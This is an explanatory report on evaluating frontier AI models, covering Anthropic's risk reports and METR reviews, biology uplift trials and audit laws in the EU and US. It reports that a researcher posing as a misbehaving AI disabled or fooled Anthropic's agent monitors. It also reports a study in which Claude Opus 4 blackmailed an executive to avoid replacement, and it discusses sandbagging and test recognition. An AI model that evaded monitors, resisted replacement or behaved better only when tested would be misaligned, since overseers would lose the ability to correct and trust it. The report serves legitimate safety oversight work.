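Once a model may have crossed a threshold, its safety depends on the safeguards. For CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also vets customers who want an exemption, pays people who report ways around the safeguards, and protects the model's weights from theft.

Testers assess safeguards by attacking them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. But the effort required had risen steeply. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get round the biology safeguards of one model, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. That much effort would stop many casual users, but perhaps not a determined group.

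The developer then decides whether to release the model, and to whom. In the strictest recent case, described in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. The company later released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems.

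For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tightened access to advanced biology help even though it judged the model below CB-2. This reduces the harm if that judgement was wrong.

Finally, the developer publishes its reasoning. Anthropic issues a system card with each new model, covering the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decision to release it. Its risk reports appear less often and cover all the company's models and the measures meant to keep them safe. Each system card explains whether the new model changes the latest risk report's conclusions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) was the first trial version of a risk report. The August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and covers models as of 15 July.

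### The doubt about Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again found that the model had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the main results. Teams again had 16 hours to solve a scientific problem with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. Since 16 hours is about two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the teams more than seven times as fast.

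Other results supported the finding. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and a team of subject experts wrote the best one. The model still overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the threshold, but he objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have shown that it had. If each model is only slightly better than the last, the company can keep judging that nothing decisive has changed. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he is not convinced that these tests would reveal the jump in advance.

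Anthropic could partly answer this objection by publishing a criterion before the next round of tests. For example, it might treat CB-2 as crossed if independent graders rated half of the generalist teams' plans at least 7 out of 10 for feasibility. Any such number would be somewhat arbitrary, as the pass marks for most AI applications are, but outsiders could then check whether the company had kept to it.

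### What happens in a real laboratory

All these tests are proxies, because they produce only a plan, a prediction or an answer. Hong and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to the feared harm in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they had 153 people with little laboratory experience attempt tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use language models.

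Access to the models made no significant difference. About four people with access (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five without it (6.6%). Those with access did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of them succeeded compared with 55.3% of the others, but chance could plausibly explain even that gap.

Benchmarks from the same period gave a very different impression. OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the virology questions on which expert virologists score 22.1%. The UK institute's 2025 report also described a study in which novices with a language model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus as novices with only the internet. These findings are compatible. Laboratory work also takes manual skill and the ability to notice when something has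 gone wrong, so a model that outscores experts on written questions can still be of limited use to a novice in the lab.

The trial is only partly reassuring. So few people finished that it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the models had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%, and it would usually have missed a doubling. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have moderately reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it.

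The result also describes models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the frontier. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since cited "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for the company's strong safeguards, in a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A new trial would help show how much has changed, but such trials take months, and Anthropic sometimes skips them for models that do not advance the frontier.

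### Who else tests the models

In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and staff from other agencies can take part, in classified settings if necessary.

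CAISI has published some of its work on foreign models, including a September 2025 evaluation that compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models complied with 8%.

The UK institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It examines their abilities in biology, chemistry and hacking, along with their safeguards and their capacity to act without human control. For hacking, it has built simulated computer networks, including a company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. This test is closer to a real attack than a security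 quiz is, but the network had no defenders, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-protected company's network.

Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are also expanding their use of private outside evaluators, despite questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. One of the most prominent evaluators is METR, an American non-profit that studies whether AI could escape human control or speed up its own development.

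METR's access has varied widely between projects. For its review of Anthropic's trial risk report, METR (2025) received the unredacted report and a draft of the company's internal review, and interviewed key employees. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) also got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a one-month study of AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies provided their best internal models and confidential information for the study.

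During that study, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, as METR (2026) describes in its June progress report. With only modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors that watch the company's AI agents. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. Testing the public version of a model could not have produced this evidence, because the monitors were internal.

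METR (2026) had less information when it tested Mythos 5.2 before release. It used ordinary API access to the model, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in and an interview with a researcher. It found a substantial improvement on tasks whose results a computer can check, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR was not paid for the work. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text.

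### METR's review of the August 2026 risk report

METR's most probing criticism of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concerns the section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. While doing important work inside a company or government, such a model could secretly act in ways that make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic judged this risk low. Its previous report had called the risk very low, according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

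Anthropic's case has eight claims. The most important are roughly these:

- The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about would probably do little harm.
- The models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has found.
- If a hidden misalignment appears only in certain situations, the expected harm is low.
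- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, or from the kind that appears only in certain situations.

The third claim shows how hard this is to establish. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, knowledge of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they do not all fail for the same reason. For example, a model that behaved well whenever it recognised a test could undermine both the behavioural tests and the company's experience with earlier models.

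Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards and the training meant to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

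The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples withheld from the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could therefore have been too confident in monitoring, one of the main safeguards.

METR's agreement with Anthropic's conclusion does not imply approval of its evidence, since a conclusion can be right even when the argument for it is weak. The reason for thinking risk is low still matters a great deal. If risk is low because models cannot yet do much harm in secret, that reason becomes less reassuring as they improve. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic already reported somewhat stronger covert abilities than in earlier models, though it did not think they raised the level of risk.

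Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on the internal report and did not inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

Later reviews should have more information to draw on. According to the journalist Akinai Kanehiro (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

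### Weak elicitation

A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failure doesn't rule out that someone with more time, money or skill could get it to succeed. Researchers at the UK institute measured part of this effect in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026). When they raised the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens on simulated network attacks, models' performance rose by up to 59%. The gains required no special skill and had not levelled off at the highest limit tested.

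For the RNA test, Anthropic set much smaller budgets of one million tokens and two hours of computer time for each attempt by Mythos 5.1. At Mythos 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, that many tokens would cost no more than $50. The scenario behind CB-2 involves a well-funded team that could spend thousands of times as much.

Anthropic also tried a more generous version of the test, with two million tokens, 24 hours and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The company says that better prompts and software reduce some of the weaknesses that kept the model below CB-2, but that gaps in ideas and knowledge remain even with persistent effort. Scores from a much wider range of budgets would make failures easier to interpret. A failure is good evidence that the model lacks the ability if scores level off as the budget grows, but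 if they are still rising at the largest budget, the test has found only a lower limit on what the model can do.

### Models that recognise a test

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that, given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Models have since improved, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recognised nearly all the traditional tests that Williams and colleagues showed it.

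Recognising a test matters if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put models in an invented company where they could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the cases in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

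The comparison does not prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because the researchers did not control what the model believed. The same chance differences between runs might have affected both its belief and its actions. But a gap that large is a strong reason not to use good behaviour in an obvious test to predict behaviour in real use.

A related problem is that a model could deliberately do badly on tests of ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. One limitation Anthropic lists in its risk report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and compare the results with records of real use, as OpenAI did when it simulated deployment.

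### Saturated tests

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the virology questions, more than twice the experts' average of 0.221. That average was a sensible warning level when models scored below it, but every recent Claude model scores far above it, so the test can no longer show whether one of them has become more dangerous.

Small differences on the same test are not informative either. Anthropic recently updated the test to suit newer models and considers the two versions equivalent. Yet Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) and lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59).

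When models score too high for a test to be informative, assessors rely on judgement instead. Anthropic has a further threshold for models that could automate AI research, because such automation might make progress too fast to control. It no longer runs its older automated tests for this threshold, since recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them. It now asks whether a model could replace its researchers, and relies mainly on what staff notice when they use the model. It also asks whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress for a sustained period. For Mythos 5.1, it answered no to both questions.

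Outsiders read similar evidence differently. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. That estimate is just below 2, but the uncertainty extends well above it. Mowshowitz thinks the company should have treated the threshold as crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

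METR had disagreed with Anthropic on this subject before. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

Readers must largely take METR's word for the figure of 1.9. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened and which of its conclusions depended on the missing evidence.

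### Results that expire

An assessment describes a model and its safeguards at one time, but developers change both. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with cautious biology safeguards. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 7 August the company had cut the number of biology requests these safeguards blocked by about 85%. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless requests, and it continued to bar riskier work such as virology. The change may well have been an improvement, but a test of the June safeguards cannot show how well the August ones work.

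Safeguards can also fail without anyone deciding to change them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that its biology classifiers had a gap that lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. Finding such a gap would have taken a regular check that the classifiers were running everywhere they were supposed to, because a red team that attacked them where they were working would have missed it.

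Models change even faster than the reports about them. METR dated its observations on an early version of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, 47 days before the model's release. The graders' estimate of how much work a model saves rose from 8.4 to 15 days between two models released in the same autumn. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 still relied on the company's August report for the overall level of misalignment risk, and that report had assessed the models of mid-July.

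METR favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over running a single test at each release. This would cover models that the company uses internally before it sells them, and give evaluators time to examine monitoring and security as well as the model. A large change between two assessments would still need its own test.

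## What do laws and agreements require of outside assessors?

METR could review Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic agreed. As of early December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States requires the developer of a frontier model to have an outsider assess it. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and six companies have promised to hire auditors before then.

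The value of requiring an outside assessment depends on who does it, what criteria they apply, who sees the result, and what happens to a company that fails.

| Law or agreement | Status in early December 2026 | Does it require an outside assessor? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Law, but these rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | For some biometric systems and for regulated products |
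| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Law, in force | No, but a voluntary code calls for one |
| California and New York laws on frontier developers | Law | No |
| Illinois law on frontier developers | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Yes, every year |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | In force, but voluntary for companies | No |
| Federal bills | Proposals | Some would |
| White House accord | Voluntary agreement | Yes, but nobody can enforce it |
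| Paris Call | Voluntary agreement | "Where appropriate" |

### High-risk systems in Europe

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts heavy duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs outside assessment under its own safety law. Others are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, marking exams, credit scoring or sorting emergency patients by urgency.

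The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself, which ISO/IEC calls a first-party assessment. The provider checks its quality management system and technical documents against the requirements, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.

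| High-risk system | Example | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics | Software that ranks job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Software that identifies faces in a crowd | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, otherwise | The same software | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
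| Part of a regulated product | Software that finds tumours on scans | Usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

EU lawmakers said the Act relies on providers and limits the role of certifiers at first because existing certifiers knew about product safety but had little experience of AI. This reason is fair, since Britain has also struggled to find qualified assessors. But a rejected job applicant then has only the provider's word that the hiring software met the requirements.

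The hospital's vendor had an experimental tool for sorting emergency patients, a use listed in Annex III. The vendor could therefore assess the tool itself unless the tool also counts as a medical device that needs a notified body. The discharge-summary assistant is not in Annex III. If it is not a medical device either, the high-risk rules do not apply to it.

When a notified body is involved, it reviews the provider's quality system and technical documents. It can examine the training and test data, and run its own tests if the provider's tests don't convince it. Its certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for a product, but a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

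The Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but sets no maximum error rate. The provider must state in the instructions for use the level of accuracy it measured. A hospital that bought the emergency tool would therefore get an accuracy figure, but probably only the provider would have checked it.

A notified body can refuse or withdraw a certificate, which keeps the system off the market. National authorities can demand documents from the provider and order it to fix or withdraw a system. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

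### The missing standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that conforms to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider may use other methods but must justify them.

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management systems for AI providers, came out that month. The rest were still in development.

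The delay was one reason why the EU amended the Act. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to the dates in the table above. It took effect six days before the original date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, explains that the postponement gives the standards committee time to finish. But the new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again.

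The October standard covers the quality-management duties of the provider's organisation. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that a company has met those duties. Providers still lack harmonised methods for measuring a system's accuracy or bias, which is the harder problem.

Finishing the standards could reduce outside assessment of biometrics. A company that sells software to identify faces in a crowd must go to a notified body until there is a full set of standards, which it could then apply to assess itself. The people who write the standards therefore influence both what assessors check and whether those assessors are outsiders. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the standards are developed (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency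 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

### General-purpose models in Europe

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to evaluate them, including by attacking them as a hostile user might, and reduce any "systemic" risks they find. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It does not require an outsider to do the evaluation.

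A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Besides running their own tests, companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test their models for risks such as help with weapons, hacking and loss of human control. They also agree to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards if there is one.

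The code allows two exceptions to outside testing before release. A company can skip the testing if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found no qualified evaluators, but it must then treat the lack of outside evidence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company that made only a weak effort to find one could also use it.

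Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It reports its evaluations, including any done by outsiders, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public may get only a summary.

A company that does not sign has to show compliance with the Act in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signing does not guarantee compliance. According to the European Parliament briefing, only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

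Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a model off the market, and fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, how these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

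Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups urge EU leaders to use the Commission's full powers. The groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and the computing power used in training. The Commission already has the legal power to test models, so it mainly needs staff and equipment.

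### American state laws

California's law on frontier developers has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but neither requires an audit. Illinois, the only other state with such a law, requires a third-party audit (DLA Piper, 2026).

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. As *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains, the act applies to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers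 only contributions made by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

From January 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it. Every year, they must also hire an independent third party to audit their compliance with the Act and their internal controls. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier model safety.

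The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate version of the bill from May, gives more detail on independence and access. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. The auditor would see unredacted documents, but the developer could require the auditor to read them on the premises and restrict note-taking.

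If a developer says in its framework that outsiders will test each new model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons, the auditor would check that the tests took place and that the company acted on the results. But the developer chooses its own threshold for acting, so a company with a lax threshold could pass the audit, as it could under ISO/IEC 42001. A threshold as loosely worded as Anthropic's CB-2 would also be hard to audit, because the auditor would have to decide whether the company's judgement was reasonable.

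The Illinois law has stronger publication requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Redactions could still hide important evidence, as they did in the public version of Anthropic's risk report.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have the audit done, and up to $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for the companies concerned and far below the EU's maximum fine, which would be $3 billion for a company with yearly revenue of $100 billion. An audit that finds serious problems could still hurt a company by alarming customers and investors, or by giving the attorney general evidence for a case.

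California has since passed two more laws that could increase the supply of auditors. SB 813 sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations, with requirements on expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). It takes effect in January 2027. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, CIO Dive reports. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but a developer that needs one to meet Illinois's requirement could start with California's registry.

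### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the federal government 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also encourages early access for some operators of critical infrastructure, so they can prepare for models that are good at finding software flaws.

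The government is the assessor here, and much of the process is secret. Agencies had 60 days to devise classified benchmarks, which the National Security Agency would use to decide which models the arrangement covers. Semafor reported that the framework for the reviews was finished on time, by 1 August, but that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish it. Secrecy is reasonable for tests that involve weapons or hacking, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

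The order forbids agencies to require a licence or advance clearance for AI products. If testers found a serious danger in the third week, they could warn the developer and ask for a delay, but the order would give them no power to impose one. Thirty days allows time for automated tests and red teaming, but not for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which takes months.

### Proposals in Congress

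None of the federal bills is law. The most detailed plan for outside assessment is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft by Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat). It would cover developers of roughly the same size as the Illinois law does, but it differs in what the assessor does and who reads the report.

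| | Illinois law (enacted) | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses? | An independent auditor that the developer hires | A federally licensed organisation that the developer hires |
| How often? | Every year | Every six months |
| Against what criteria? | The Act's requirements, including the developer's own framework | The same kind of requirements, and whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk enough |
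| Who sees the result? | State authorities and the public, with redactions | The federal government and states that opt in; the public gets summaries of combined findings |
| What can a violation cost? | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million each | Up to $1 million a day |

The draft would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audit by having the assessor judge whether the framework itself is adequate. The draft's criterion is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This could permit very dangerous models. For example, a model with $200 billion of expected benefits and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would pass on a simple calculation, because the expected damage is $100 billion. The assessor would also have to forecast the benefits, which experts in testing models are not trained to do.

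CAISI, the government's testing centre, would license the assessors. An applicant would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit its proposed benchmarks and methods, and the centre's director would have to find every part of the plan adequate. That requirement would be hard to meet at present, because it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). If the director applied the rule strictly, there might be no licensed assessors.

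Assessors would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to report any important limits on that access. If new information undermined an earlier finding, they would have seven days to tell the government, which would help address the problem of results going out of date.

The draft also protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A small evaluator might otherwise be unable to buy insurance and would refuse the work, but the protection also gives assessors less to lose from carelessness. The main penalty for an assessor would be losing its licence, which the director would have to revoke if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough.

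These provisions would expire three years after the Act became law. The first audit would be due within a year, so each developer would undergo only four or five audits before then. For the same three years, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. That could block enforcement of at least part of the Illinois law, although the draft lets states regulate what happens once a model is in use.

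More recent proposals would give the government a larger role. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), three would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

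The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could examine models that a company uses internally and watch how its safeguards work day to day. The METR researcher's weeks inside Anthropic suggest that working on site helps. American bank regulators already station examiners at the largest banks. A known risk is that examiners come to see things as the company does, which regulators can reduce by rotating them. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

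### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the accord calls for:

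- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

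This resembles how large companies oversee their accounts, with internal auditors, an outside firm and an audit committee. But financial auditors work to detailed professional standards, while under the accord each company decides what its controls should achieve. People also disagree about who counts as independent.

The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports the following deadlines:

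| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

There is no set date for finishing an audit. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The auditor might start work a month before the company has settled the standards for its controls, and the board committee might meet before the auditor has found anything. Some delay is reasonable because a serious audit of a frontier developer takes time, but a date for the first report would have made the promise much easier to check.

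The accord names the board committee as the recipient of the auditors' reports. Unless a company publishes them, its customers will not learn what the auditors found. The accord has no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

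Those involved disagree about whether the accord is enough. Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The text says laws or regulations may follow. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

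Even so, the accord could have an effect before any audit law does. The Illinois audits start a year after the accord's January deadline, and an auditor hired now could find problems while there is still time to fix them. Companies that must comply with the Illinois law will also need practice, and Levi and colleagues suggest they consider a trial audit before the law requires one.

### The Paris Call

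On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, The Next Web, November 2026). The American and Chinese governments did not sign it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Paris Call and the White House accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed only the accord.

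The Paris Call's signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, which the accord's four layers do not cover. This could be useful, because a flaw that one company finds may affect others, and an incident can cross borders within minutes. The Paris Call is weaker than the accord on outside assessment. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", with no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company could keep that promise without any outside testing by deciding that none was appropriate.

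## How far apart are accredited assessment and frontier evaluation?

To meet the White House accord, a company could hire an accredited certifier or a research group like METR. The two would look at different things and follow different rules. The table compares examples of four kinds of assessment: an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, a test by one of Singapore's accredited firms, CAISI's tests of American models, and METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report.

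| | Management-system audit | Application test by an accredited firm | Government test before release | Evaluator's review of a risk report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | How a company manages its AI | One application | One model | A developer's argument that risk is low |
| Criteria | A published standard and the company's own objectives | Measures and pass marks that the client and the firm agree on | Chosen by the government, partly secret | The reviewers' judgement of whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
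| Access | Staff, documents and a sample of records | The application, and as much of its design as the client shares | The model, sometimes without safeguards | The unredacted report |
| Proof of competence | Accreditation under international standards | Accreditation by a national programme | The agency's own standing | Track record |
| Independence | Detailed rules, but the client chooses and pays | The client usually chooses and pays | A public body, but developers take part voluntarily | No fee from the developer, which could have vetoed publication |
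| Stated uncertainty | A disclaimer that auditors saw only a sample | Not among the published criteria for accreditation | No public rule | Confidence expressed in words |
| Validity period | Three years, with yearly visits | None for the test; one year for the firm's accreditation | None | None |
| Publication | The certificate, but not the audit report | Up to the client | Some results | The full review, unless the developer objects |

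### What each practice lacks

Certifiers must follow rules about their own conduct, such as not advising the companies they audit, and an accreditation body checks that they comply. Frontier evaluators have only a voluntary equivalent. In December 2025 METR, RAND, Transluce and several other organisations formed the AI Evaluator Forum, whose first standard is AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators who follow it disclose conflicts of interest and any limits on their access or on what they may publish, and refuse pay that depends on the result.

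Unlike certificates, METR's reviews have no expiry date, so someone who reads the October review next summer will have to work out whether it still applies to the models then on sale.

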